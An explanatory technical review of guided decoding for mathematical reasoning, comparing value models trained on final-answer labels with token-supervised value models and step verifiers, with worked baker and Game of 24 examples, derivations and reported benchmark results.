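# Value models trained on final answers for guided decoding, compared with step verifiers

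## Scoring unfinished solutions: the background

Guided decoding steers a language model while it writes. The model proposes several continuations of an unfinished text, a second model scores them, and the first model continues only the highest-scoring ones. Researchers use it mostly on problems that take many steps and have a checkable answer, such as school mathematics. They disagree about how to train the second model. One option is to train it only on whether complete solutions reached the right answer, and the other is to train it on judgements of individual steps.

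A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. A model that has learned to show its working writes intermediate steps this way before it states an answer. The model that writes the solution is called the generator, and the question plus everything written before the final answer is called a partial solution.

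The running example is a small problem. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? One good solution has three steps: 4 × 12 = 48 rolls, 48 − 30 = 18 left, 18 ÷ 6 = 3 bags.

### How an early error spreads

Each new token depends on the earlier ones, including any mistakes. If the generator writes 48 − 30 = 28, the natural next step is to divide 28 by 6, and the answer will be wrong even if the division is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, described this as the central weakness of language models in mathematics: "Solutions that veer off-course quickly become unrecoverable."

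The simplest model assumes that each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that no error is ever repaired. All t steps are then right with probability p^t, so at p = 0.95 a twenty-step solution succeeds about 36% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the length at which the success rate drops to one half. This length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999.

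Real models depart from the product formula in both directions. Sinha's group asked models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied dictionary, one number per turn. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were still error-free by turn 15. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a larger share of mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Earlier errors therefore made later ones more likely, which is worse than the formula assumes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

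Models also recover from errors, but less often when the problem is harder for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that a model had got right, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and in 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. The alterations were to numbers in GSM8K and to statements in BIG-Bench Hard, but difficulty seems to explain the gap, because altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of continuations on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic.

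Training for long reasoning reduced the damage in that experiment but did not remove it everywhere. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, gave two reasoning models a nearly complete solution as their first step, with the answer inside it either intact or shifted by 1 or 10. The shift cut accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for the other. This is a harsh test because the planted text looks like finished work. On their benchmark of flawed first steps, eight reasoning models lost at most 11.4%. Current models can recover from an early error on an easy problem, but an early error still does a lot of harm on problems near the limit of their ability.

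### Labels and the models that learn from them

Suppose the generator answers the baker's question with 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 30 = 28, then "5 bags". An outcome label is one mark for the whole solution, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so this solution gets 0. Step labels mark the intermediate steps, so the multiplication gets 1 and the subtraction gets 0. Step labels can come from a person, a rule, a judging model or rollouts.

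A rollout is a completion that the generator writes from a given partial solution, to see whether it ends right. Stop the generator after "4 × 12 = 48", have it finish ten times, and if eight of the ten end in 3 bags, the estimated value of that partial solution is 0.8. Value has an exact meaning here:

V(s) = Pr(the final answer is right, given that this generator continues from partial solution s).

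It belongs to the pair of partial solution and generator. A stronger generator gives the same half-written page a higher value.

| Scoring model | Labels in training | What the score estimates | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | outcome labels | whether a finished solution's answer is right | ranking finished solutions |
| Outcome-supervised value model (OVM) | outcome labels | the value of a partial solution | choosing which partial solutions continue |
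| Step verifier, or process reward model (PRM) | step labels | whatever the step labels record, usually whether the step is right | both |

The literature uses these names inconsistently. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines an ORM as a model that predicts after every token whether the final answer will be correct. Under that definition, an ORM and an OVM are the same network used for two different purposes. Lambert reserves "value function" for models trained alongside a changing generator. He calls a model a PRM if its training loss uses one label per step, even if those labels came from rollouts and final answers. Here, "value model" means any trained model that predicts value, and "OVM" means one that learned to do so from outcome labels only.

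### Choosing among finished solutions

The simplest use of a scorer is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions independently, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. *FUSE* (2026) notes that developers have credited such schemes with a major part in language models' gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Majority voting samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer, so it needs no scorer.

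Majority voting and best-of-N can disagree. Suppose five attempts at the baker's problem end in 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 bags, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. The vote returns 5, which is wrong, and best-of-N returns 3, which is correct. If the scorer had given one of the 5s a score of 0.95, best-of-N would have been wrong too. The two methods can also be combined. With 100 samples, Cobbe's team got the best results by letting only the three to five top-scored solutions vote.

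Neither method can return a correct answer that is missing from the sample. Both also require generating every solution in full, including those that went wrong in the first line.

### Choosing while the solution is unfinished

Step-level beam search selects among partial solutions during generation. It has two settings, K, the number of candidates per round, and b, the number kept. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) describe one version in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. The generator writes K first steps, and the scorer keeps the best b. Each of these then gets K/b continuations, which brings the number of candidates back to K, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The search returns the complete solution with the highest final score.

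Take K = 4 and b = 2 on the baker's problem, with invented scores. The generator writes four first steps:

- A: "4 × 12 = 48 rolls", score 0.80
- B: "4 + 12 = 16 rolls", score 0.05
- C: "First find how many rolls are left after the sale", score 0.62
- D: "30 ÷ 6 = 5 bags' worth sold", score 0.30

A and C survive. Each gets two continuations:

- A1: "48 − 30 = 18 left", score 0.93
- A2: "48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags", score 0.40
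- C1: "4 × 12 − 30 = 18 left", score 0.91
- C2: "12 × 4 = 46 rolls", score 0.08

The search keeps A1 and C1, and one more round finishes both. Over three rounds the generator has written twelve steps, as many as in four complete three-step solutions, but none of them continue B. D's arithmetic is right and it can lead to the answer (48 ÷ 6 = 8, and 8 − 5 = 3), but this generator seldom continues it that way, so D scores low and the search drops it.

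Checking a solution as it is written can greatly reduce how much the generator has to write. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the generator gets each right half the time. One complete attempt in 32 succeeds, so a right solution takes 160 steps of writing on average. With a perfect check after each step, it takes ten. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a random typist who has A keys. If a perfect checker looks every g characters, getting each stretch right takes on the order of A^g attempts. The paper treats best-of-N and beam search as the two ends of one scale, with g equal to the whole solution in best-of-N and to a single step in beam search. Neither end is always best. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a strong mathematical generator peaked about 4% higher with a check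 every third step than with one at every step, while a weaker general-purpose model did best with a check at every step.

Real scorers are imperfect but can still save some computation. Liao's group had reasoning models write 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored the openings with a step verifier and finished only the most promising. Majority voting over the finished solutions kept its accuracy with up to 70% less computation. Full beam search with a step verifier is also in current use. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that it lets the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model match the 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets.

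In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that once pruning has removed every partial solution that leads to a given right answer, no later computation can recover that answer. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it keeps every candidate until the end. Hariri and colleagues add that for pruning, the ranking of rival partial solutions within one problem often matters more than whether their scores are accurate as probabilities.

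In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a filtered form of beam search whose dominant term grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. In known guarantees for best-of-N, the difficulty term can grow exponentially with length. Their search prunes by the generator's own probabilities, and the guarantee assumes that the right path is, at every length, more probable than every rival by a fixed margin per token. They also construct a case where this assumption fails and a search with b = 1 loses the right path at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. Step-by-step search therefore depends on the quality of the score used for pruning, and the generator's own probabilities are a poor score when the likely-looking path is wrong.

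### From verifiers to value models

Trained scorers of this kind go back to Cobbe's team at OpenAI. The team also released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labelled solutions. At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

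By default, the verifier predicted after every token whether the final answer would be right. The team called this "a token-level value function". It improved more slowly at first than a solution-level verifier, which makes one prediction at the end of each solution, because judging a partial solution is harder and noisier than judging a whole one. But it ended up performing better, and it was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. The team guessed that the extra predictions pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers. However, with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the solution-level verifier reached about the same level, so much of the token-level verifier's advantage may have been protection against overfitting. The team used the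 predictions only to rank finished solutions, not to steer the generator.

Researchers then turned to step labels. Uesato and colleagues compared them with final-answer labels in 2022, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that step labels were clearly better for picking correct solutions from finished candidates. Yu and colleagues accept that result but claim that it does not carry over to unfinished solutions, for which they argue final-answer labels should be preferred. Their model, the OVM, is still used as a point of comparison. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) calls it competitive in beam search, though 4.9% behind that paper's own method on two mathematics sets at the widest search setting.

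### The argument for outcome labels

Their case rests on four premises, and each could fail on its own.

1. Outcome labels teach value. If a model has to predict the final label from every point in a solution, its best prediction at each point is the share of solutions passing through that point that end right. This describes the ideal result of training, which a real model reaches only approximately.

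2. Value is the right thing to steer by. The purpose of the search is a right final answer, so the score should look ahead to it. Hariri and colleagues agree for a search that commits to one partial solution and returns one completion of it. When a search collects several finished solutions and chooses among them later, the worth of a branch also depends on what the others have delivered, and value is no longer exactly the best score.

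3. Step labels teach something else, namely whether the steps so far are correct. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct, yet it leaves 10, 13 and 13, from which nobody can reach 24. Yu and colleagues concede that labellers could also mark whether a step helps. Labels from rollouts already do something close to that, so the premise holds for labels of correctness and not for step labels of every kind.

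4. Outcome labels are far cheaper. A program can compare a final answer with a known one, whereas step labels in the early work came from people reading each line, at a cost that Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe as hard to scale. The saving is per label. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that a value model could need a considerably larger training set than a step verifier.

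## How labels on final answers train a value model

The first premise is that a model can learn the value of partial solutions from outcome labels. A short algebraic argument proves this for the case where every partial solution appears many times in the training data. Real training data fall far short of this, so whether the premise holds in practice depends on how well a network generalises from single, noisy labels.

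### The training procedure

Yu and colleagues collect training data the same way as for Cobbe's verifier, by sampling n solutions per question and giving each an outcome label. They then copy that label to every token of the solution. A wrong solution of sixty tokens becomes sixty training examples, all labelled 0. The first example is the question plus the first token, the second is the question plus the first two tokens, and so on up to the full solution.

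The value model is a copy of the generator with a small extra layer that turns its output at each token into one number. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the label. Yu et al. also keep training the network to predict the next token, as Cobbe et al. did. Some later work replaces squared error with cross-entropy, which for a score v equals −ln v when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − v) when it is 0.

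Copying a solution's final label to every step can give a correct step a 0, as happens to the multiplication in the baker's solution that ends in "5 bags". When the method works, it is because other solutions contain the same multiplication and end in 3 bags, so the multiplication gets a 1 there.

### Why the best fit is a probability

Suppose the training data contain ten solutions to the baker's problem that begin with "First find how many rolls are left after the sale", and ten that begin with "30 ÷ 6 = 5 bags' worth sold". Seven of the first ten reach the correct answer, and three of the second ten do.

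At the end of the first opening, the model meets the same input ten times, with seven 1s and three 0s as labels. The same input always produces the same output, so the model has to settle on a single score v for all ten. Its total squared error is

L(v) = 7(v − 1)² + 3v².

A score of 1 costs 3.0, a score of 0.5 costs 2.5, and a score of 0.7 costs 2.1, which is the minimum. For k right endings out of n, the loss and its derivative are

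L(v) = k(v − 1)² + (n − k)v²

dL/dv = 2k(v − 1) + 2(n − k)v = 2(nv − k).

The derivative of the squared error is zero at v = k/n, the share of solutions through this point that end correctly. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss, −k ln v − (n − k) ln(1 − v), is also zero there. Yu's group write out the squared error for all questions, solutions and positions at once. Each distinct partial solution has its own terms in the sum, so they can minimise the terms for each one separately. As n grows, k/n approaches V(s), the generator's true chance of success from that point. Although nobody labelled the openings, the first ends up with a score near 0.7 and the second with one near 0.3, so a search ranks the first higher.

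The value of a partial solution is the average of the values of its possible next steps, weighted by how often the generator writes each (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*). Suppose eight of the ten solutions with the first opening continue with "4 × 12 − 30 = 18 left", and seven of those eight reach the right answer. The other two continue with "12 × 4 = 46 rolls", and both reach a wrong answer. The two next steps then have values of 7/8 and 0, so the value of the opening is 0.8 × 7/8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7, which matches the seven correct solutions out of ten.

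### Partial solutions that occur only once

The derivation assumes that v can be set separately for every partial solution. That is harmless when each one occurs ten times, but most occur only once, because two solutions that both reach 48 rolls usually differ in wording before that point. For a partial solution that occurs once, k/n is either 0 or 1. By the derivation, then, the model that best fits a real training set is one that has memorised how every solution ended, and it would be no help on a new question.

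A slightly different calculation rescues the premise. Take a partial solution s, draw one completion at random, and call its label y. The expected squared error of a score v is

E[(v − y)²] = (v − V(s))² + V(s)(1 − V(s)).

The second term does not depend on v, so even a single label pulls the score towards V(s) on average, although each label is either 0 or 1. In practice, the network averages the labels. It gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a label on one partial solution also moves the scores of others like it. If the network treats fifty wordings of "48 rolls, 18 left" as the same situation, it is in effect pooling fifty labels.

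The proof does not guarantee that a network will pool the right partial solutions. A model could recognise the question, ignore everything after it, and score every partial solution at the generator's overall success rate on that question. On a training set that mixes easy and hard questions, this would reduce the loss considerably, but the model would be useless for choosing between two candidate steps. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned step-by-step values.

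### The noise in a sampled value

The term V(s)(1 − V(s)) is the variance of a single label. It is largest at V(s) = 1/2, where the label's standard deviation is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels are therefore noisiest for partial solutions that the generator is about as likely to finish correctly as incorrectly, which are the ones a search most needs to tell apart. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the copied outcome as an unbiased training target that may suffer from high variance.

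Using more rollouts reduces the noise but takes more compute. The success rate of W independent completions from the same partial solution has variance V(1 − V)/W. At V = 1/2, the standard deviation is 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.05 with a hundred. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) adds that rollouts from one starting point are correlated in practice, so extra ones reduce the noise less than independent ones would.

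Sun's group show that no other unbiased estimate built from the same rollouts has a lower variance than the plain success rate. Improving on it takes more information, which they get from the next step. Since a step's value is the average of the values that follow it, the success rate measured one step later is also an unbiased estimate of the current value, and a weighted mix of the two can be less noisy than either. In the baker's example, with eight rollouts at each point, the best mix puts about 84% of the weight on the step's own rollouts. This lowers the variance from 0.026 to 0.022, about as much as one or two extra rollouts would. In the group's simulation, the mix made eight rollouts about as good as ten.

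The verifiers were trained on 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and used in beam search. On MATH-500, the mixed labels raised accuracy from 56.4% to 57.8% with one base model for the verifier and from 46.4% to 47.2% with another. On GSM8K, the gains were 0.8 and 0.1 points. Small gains would be expected from a correction equivalent to two rollouts. An OVM has no rollouts to average, so the same noise is most severe there, with W = 1.

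### Whose chance of success

Because value depends on the generator, only some labels are valid. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) shows which ones are valid for a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The model runs undisturbed up to some point, and random noise is added to every later step. The outcome is a valid label for the state at that point and for the states after it, because the noisy process generates everything that follows them, but not for earlier states, which were followed by some undisturbed steps first.

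If a person corrects the second line of a solution and the generator finishes it, the outcome is an unbiased estimate of the value after the correction. As a label for the first line, however, it estimates how often the generator succeeds with a human editor's help. Values also depend on the sampling settings. A generator that samples at a higher temperature picks unlikely tokens more often, so it counts as a different generator with different values.

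A value model therefore goes out of date when its generator changes. According to *V0* (2026), an ordinary value model represents the generator implicitly in its parameters, so it needs continuous training while the generator is learning. The paper's proposed model, V0, instead takes a record of the generator's past performance as part of its input. It predicts success at "state zero", before the generator has written anything, so it cannot rank steps. Venkatraman and his co-authors suggest pretraining the value model on solutions from many different generators, but they leave this for future work. Yu's group did not test how well their model generalises.

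### Scores for unguided completion, used to guide

The labels record whether the generator's final answer was correct when it finished a solution without search. A value of 0.7 for a partial solution therefore means that the generator would succeed seven times in ten if it continued without search. In guided decoding, the search keeps selecting among later steps, so the true chance of success is usually higher than the value.

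Choosing by these scores still improves on the generator because of the averaging rule. Step-level beam search with b = 1, for example, keeps only the best of K next steps. A single sampled step has an average value of exactly V(s), so the best of K has an average value of at least V(s). The same holds in every later round. A complete solution has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the guided search succeeds at least as often as the unguided generator.

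In the baker's example, a single draw after the first opening has an average value of 0.70. With two draws, the search has to take the bad step only if both are bad, which happens 4% of the time, so the average rises to 0.96 × 7/8 = 0.84.

This guarantee assumes exact values, and it does not make the choices optimal. Labels from unguided completions undervalue positions where good and bad continuations are easy to tell apart. For example, suppose partial solution X leads only to next steps of value 0.6, while Y leads to a step of value 1 half the time and a step of value 0 otherwise. The search keeps X because its value is 0.6 and Y's is 0.5. But if the search can make one more selection, between two sampled steps, it would succeed 60% of the time from X and 75% of the time from Y.

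In GSM8K experiments by Yu's group, under 35% of the generator's own samples were correct. Guidance by the outcome-supervised value model (OVM) raised the share of correct answers among the final candidates to over 65%.

### Counting outcomes instead of copying them

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the main objection to copied labels in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They accept that a model trained on these labels can learn value, but only "indirectly and implicitly", and argue that this makes its estimates less accurate. Their alternative, the token-supervised value model (TVM), learns from labels that are already averages.

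A token's label is the share of solutions that reach the correct answer, among all sampled solutions to the question that are identical up to and including that token. In the paper's example, three solutions to a problem about ears of corn, whose answer is 357, begin with the same words. Only one is correct, so every token in the shared opening gets 1/3. One wrong solution then branches off and ends in 656, so its remaining tokens get 0. The other two stay identical for a while longer, and the tokens they share there get 1/2. After they diverge, the correct solution's tokens get 1 and the wrong one's get 0.

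The counts need no extra sampling because they come from solutions that the trainers already have. Running even one new rollout from every token of a 200-token solution would mean generating almost 20,000 more tokens. The labels also use only final answers, so a TVM is a kind of OVM as this report uses the term. The dispute is about how to apply outcome labels, and neither side uses step labels.

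Lee's group compared the two kinds of model on the GSM8K test set. They estimated the true value at each token by sampling 256 solutions per problem and counting in the same way. For the Mistral 7B generator, the root mean squared error was 0.2813 with copied labels and 0.2575 with counted ones, which is about 8% lower. For a version of Mistral fine-tuned on MetaMath, a mathematics training set, the errors were 0.2471 and 0.2406, a difference of under 3%.

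Both models' measured errors include noise from estimating the "true" values. Late in a solution, few of the 256 samples still share the same opening, and where only one does, the "true" value is that sample's own 0 or 1, so even a perfect value model would show an error. The noise affects both models alike, so their ranking holds, but the percentages probably understate how much closer the TVM came to the true values.

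It is less clear why counted labels should help at all. Take a partial solution that occurs m times with k right endings. Completing the square in the copied-label loss gives

k(v − 1)² + (m − k)v² = m(v − k/m)² + k(m − k)/m.

The first term on the right is the TVM's loss for those m occurrences, and the second does not depend on v. With squared error, which the TVM uses and which Lee's group call typical for copied labels, the two losses over the whole training set differ only by a constant, so they have the same minimum and the same slope everywhere. "Implicit" and "explicit" supervision therefore define the same target, and the measured gap must come from how training proceeds. Networks learn from small batches, where averaged labels give a steadier signal than 0s and 1s. Differences in tuning could also contribute.

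The benefit must also shrink later in the solution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that with few samples, the solutions may hardly overlap after the first 15 to 20 tokens, and from there on the counted labels are the same 0s and 1s as the copied ones. With 100 samples per GSM8K problem, they found two solutions that shared their first 93 tokens, up to the middle of the fourth step.

The TVM did well in search. The table shows accuracy in step-level beam search with K = 40 and b = 10. Lee et al. call the copied-label model an ORM. The step verifier is Math-Shepherd, which gets its step labels from rollouts.

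| Generator and test set | Copied outcome labels | Step verifier | TVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 86.7% | not tested | 87.7% |
| Mistral 7B MetaMath, GSM8K | 87.8% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 88.1% | not tested | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 8B MetaMath, GSM8K | 89.7% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Mistral 7B MetaMath, MATH | 36.8% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 8B MetaMath, MATH | 42.4% | 42.2% | 45.0% |

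The TVM comes first in every row, though by small absolute margins. One point on GSM8K is about 13 problems, and so is the margin of roughly two and a half points on the 500 MATH problems. The copied-label model also equals or beats the step verifier in all four rows that have both, which favours Yu's side of the argument even though the experimenters set out to criticise it. Lee's group attribute the step verifier's weakness to its labels, which mark a whole step as wrong for one slip at its end, so the verifier learns to score promising steps too low.

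Best-of-N did not always give the same ranking. When choosing from 256 finished MATH solutions by Llama 3 8B MetaMath, the step verifier reached 44.4%, the copied-label model 43.8% and the TVM 43.4%.

The average error in value predicts these results poorly. Counted labels reduced the error nearly four times as much for plain Mistral as for the MetaMath version, yet the two models improved almost equally in beam search on GSM8K. This fits Hariri and colleagues' point that pruning depends on how a scorer ranks competing partial solutions to the same problem, which an average over all tokens and problems can easily hide.

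### Values that are too flat

Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence about what a value model learns from copied labels. There the value model is called a critic, and it trains alongside a generator that keeps changing. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured the value at 19 points in each of 64 solutions by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. The measured values often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's scores hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

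One cause that they propose follows from an identity. Let a solution have T tokens, scores v₁ to v_T with mean m, and outcome R. Then

average of (v_t − R)² = (m − R)² + average of (v_t − m)².

The last term is the variance of the scores within the solution, so for any single solution the copied label penalises a model for changing its score. This is consistent with the earlier derivation. If many solutions share an opening and then end differently, their labels together push the scores apart where the solutions diverge, and the best fit is still the true value. But this depends on the network recognising the shared opening. When it doesn't, little counteracts the pressure towards a constant score. Li's group also point to a second cause. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same context, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same update many times.

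One remedy is to apply the loss only at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a solution, plus a fourth near the end if the solution is long. The critic's squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the first three points. The generator trained with this critic averaged 45.6% on seven mathematics sets, against 37.6% with labels at every token. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than labelling every token, so the gain depended on the spacing of the points as well as their small number.

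An OVM for guided decoding has an easier task than these critics because its generator stays fixed and it may train on a hundred solutions per question, where the critic had eight per batch. But it learns from the same copied labels, and nobody in these studies checked an OVM for flatness in the same way. If an OVM is flat, its scores mostly reflect how hard the question is and do little to guide a search.

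### Showing the value model other solutions

A value model must infer from a partial solution both the right answer and how the generator tends to continue. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) helps with both by adding to the model's input, during training, other solutions that the same generator wrote to the same question, each marked with its outcome. The label for each partial solution is still copied from the outcome of the full solution.

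The experiment used a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, with 32 solutions per question. The scores were tested at nine points in each of 16 solutions by sampling eight completions from every point. Giving the model other solutions reduced the error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third. The test is small, but the reduction is much larger than Lee's group obtained by changing the labels. Giving the model the correct answer instead of other solutions also reduced the error, but by less.

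The extra solutions can make the true value easier for a network to estimate, but they don't change it. Once the question and the partial solution are fixed, a separately sampled solution has no effect on how the generator will finish this one. Venkatraman's group also observe that context can help even when the model could in principle have worked out everything in it. In their experiments, value models given a reference answer or other sampled solutions explained more of the variation in outcomes on every task. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the value model was given the solved grid and no longer had to solve most of the puzzle to judge a move.

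The context must exclude the solution the model is scoring and that solution's outcome. When Manvi's group included them, training loss dropped to zero because the model could read the label from its input, and its scores did not correlate with those of the properly trained model.

Using the scores to train the generator gives further evidence that they are accurate. In one setting, Manvi and colleagues judged each token only by the change in value it brought. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 9.5% to 29.3%, compared with 11.5% when the values were learned without context.

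Guided decoding cannot use this context directly, because marking the other solutions right or wrong requires the answer, which is unknown for a new question. The better-informed model could still serve as a teacher whose scores replace the noisy 0s and 1s in training an ordinary value model. Manvi's group ran a version of that experiment for another purpose. A model without context, trained on the teacher's scores, reached a correlation of 0.57 with the teacher on new solutions, and one given the correct answer reached 0.70. They conclude that missing information now limits value models more than noisy labels do. These correlations are measured against the teacher's scores, not sampled completions, but if the conclusion is right, cleaner outcome labels alone will not make an ordinary value model accurate.

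## Value, step correctness and progress

Even a perfectly trained value model would guide decoding poorly if value were the wrong quantity to use. The second premise is that value is the right quantity, and the third is that step labels train a model to predict something else. Both premises depend on what a step's score measures, and researchers have used at least four measures.

### Four ways for a step to be good

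Let a step take the generator from partial solution s to a longer partial solution s′.

- The step is valid if it is correct given what comes before it.
- The step is helpful if it lies on some correct route to the answer.
- The value after the step is V(s′), the generator's chance of a right final answer from there.
- The advantage of the step, also called progress, is V(s′) − V(s), the change in value that it brings.

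The Game of 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13 shows how they differ. The step 4 + 9 = 13 is valid but a dead end, because it leaves 10, 13 and 13. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 169 or 1, and none of these makes 24 with the 10. Combining the 10 with a 13 gives 23, 3, 130, 1.3 or 10/13, and none of these makes 24 with the other 13. The steps 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6 are also valid, and both can lead to 24. The first leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. The second leaves 6, 9 and 13, and (13 − 9) × 6 = 24.

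The table adds invented values for a weak generator that solves this puzzle one time in ten.

| First step | Valid | Helpful | Value after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | yes | no | 0 | −0.10 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | yes | yes | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | yes | yes | 0.40 | +0.30 |

A validity check rates all three steps the same. A helpfulness check rules out the dead end but rates the other two the same. Value and advantage also distinguish those two by how likely this generator is to solve the puzzle from each. They depend on the generator, whereas validity and helpfulness depend only on the puzzle. A perfect player wins from any solvable position, so for that player both helpful steps would have a value of 1 and an advantage of 0.

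An invalid step can also have a high value. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma-2-9B-IT recovered from nearly all the altered steps on GSM8K.

Validity and helpfulness differ more often in some tasks than in others. Yu and colleagues labelled the steps of their training solutions for both. For the Game of 24, a program marked a step valid if its arithmetic was right and it used only available numbers, and helpful if it matched one of the puzzle's enumerated solutions. The two labels agreed on 56.9% of steps. For GSM8K, GPT-4 sorted steps into correct, incorrect and unnecessary (valid but unhelpful), and the labels agreed on 98.6% of steps.

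The difference arises because a step in the Game of 24 uses up two numbers, so even a valid step can make the answer unreachable. Valid steps in a word problem use up nothing, and the solver can always return to the facts in the question. Mathematical proofs and school algebra are like word problems in this respect, while puzzles with limited moves are like the Game of 24.

GPT-4 called only 1.4% of steps on GSM8K unnecessary. Yu's group read the other 98.6% as showing that valid steps usually lead to right answers, which is a broader claim than the figure supports. The baker's step "30 ÷ 6 = 5 bags' worth sold" was valid and helpful, yet it scored only 0.30. A valid step can therefore have a low value even on a dataset where nearly all valid steps are helpful.

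### Where step labels come from

The third premise treats step labels as labels of correctness. Whether they are depends on who or what produced them.

Human labellers usually judge whether a step is valid. Lightman's group trained their verifier on PRM800K, a set of human judgements that grade steps in solutions to MATH problems as good, neutral or bad. Pan and colleagues report that, to save effort, Lightman's group sent the reviewers mainly solutions that looked convincing but were wrong.

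Rules can label a step's validity or helpfulness, but only where a program can check the step or list all the solutions, as in the Game of 24. For word problems, some researchers have instead compared each step with the steps of a reference solution. This penalises good steps that the reference does not contain.

A judging model is a language model that reads the solution and grades each step. Its instructions determine what the labels measure, and its mistakes become errors in the labels. On 116 GSM8K solutions, GPT-4's step grades agreed with those of three human annotators 86% to 87% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88% to 91%).

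Step labels made from rollouts measure value. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this method. It rates a step by how likely the step is to lead to a right answer, and estimates this by having a language model, the completer, finish the solution N times from that step. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. For their main verifiers, the researchers sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and had the 7-billion-parameter LLemma finish each partial solution eight times. This produced step labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions.

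The soft label is an estimate of V(s′) for the completer. The hard label estimates a different number. If the completer succeeds with probability V, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − V)^N.

With N = 8, the expected hard label is 0.57 at V = 0.1 and 0.996 at V = 0.5. The order of steps stays the same, but every step with V of at least 0.5 scores close to 1. As N grows, the expected label approaches 1 for every step from which the completer has any chance of reaching the correct answer, even by luck.

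A small test by Wang's group fits this. They labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared these labels with rollout labels. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard rollout labels matched the human ones on 86% of the steps. At larger N the hard labels matched less often, which the group attributes to false positives, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well, so the group used hard labels for convenience.

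The 86% agreement is also a measure of how far value and validity overlap on easy problems. Labels based on matching a reference solution agreed with the human judgements on at most 75.6% of steps, so counting completions that reached the right answer was a better guide to correctness. But the quality of the completion-based labels depended on the completer, and they became much worse when the researchers removed the test questions from its training data.

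Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) conclude in *ReST-RL* that Math-Shepherd's soft label is a special case of a value target. Their value model predicts the expected final reward of a partial program, not the correctness of its latest line. This is useful for code, where a single line may be hard to judge but tests can check the finished program. The reward also need not be 0 or 1.

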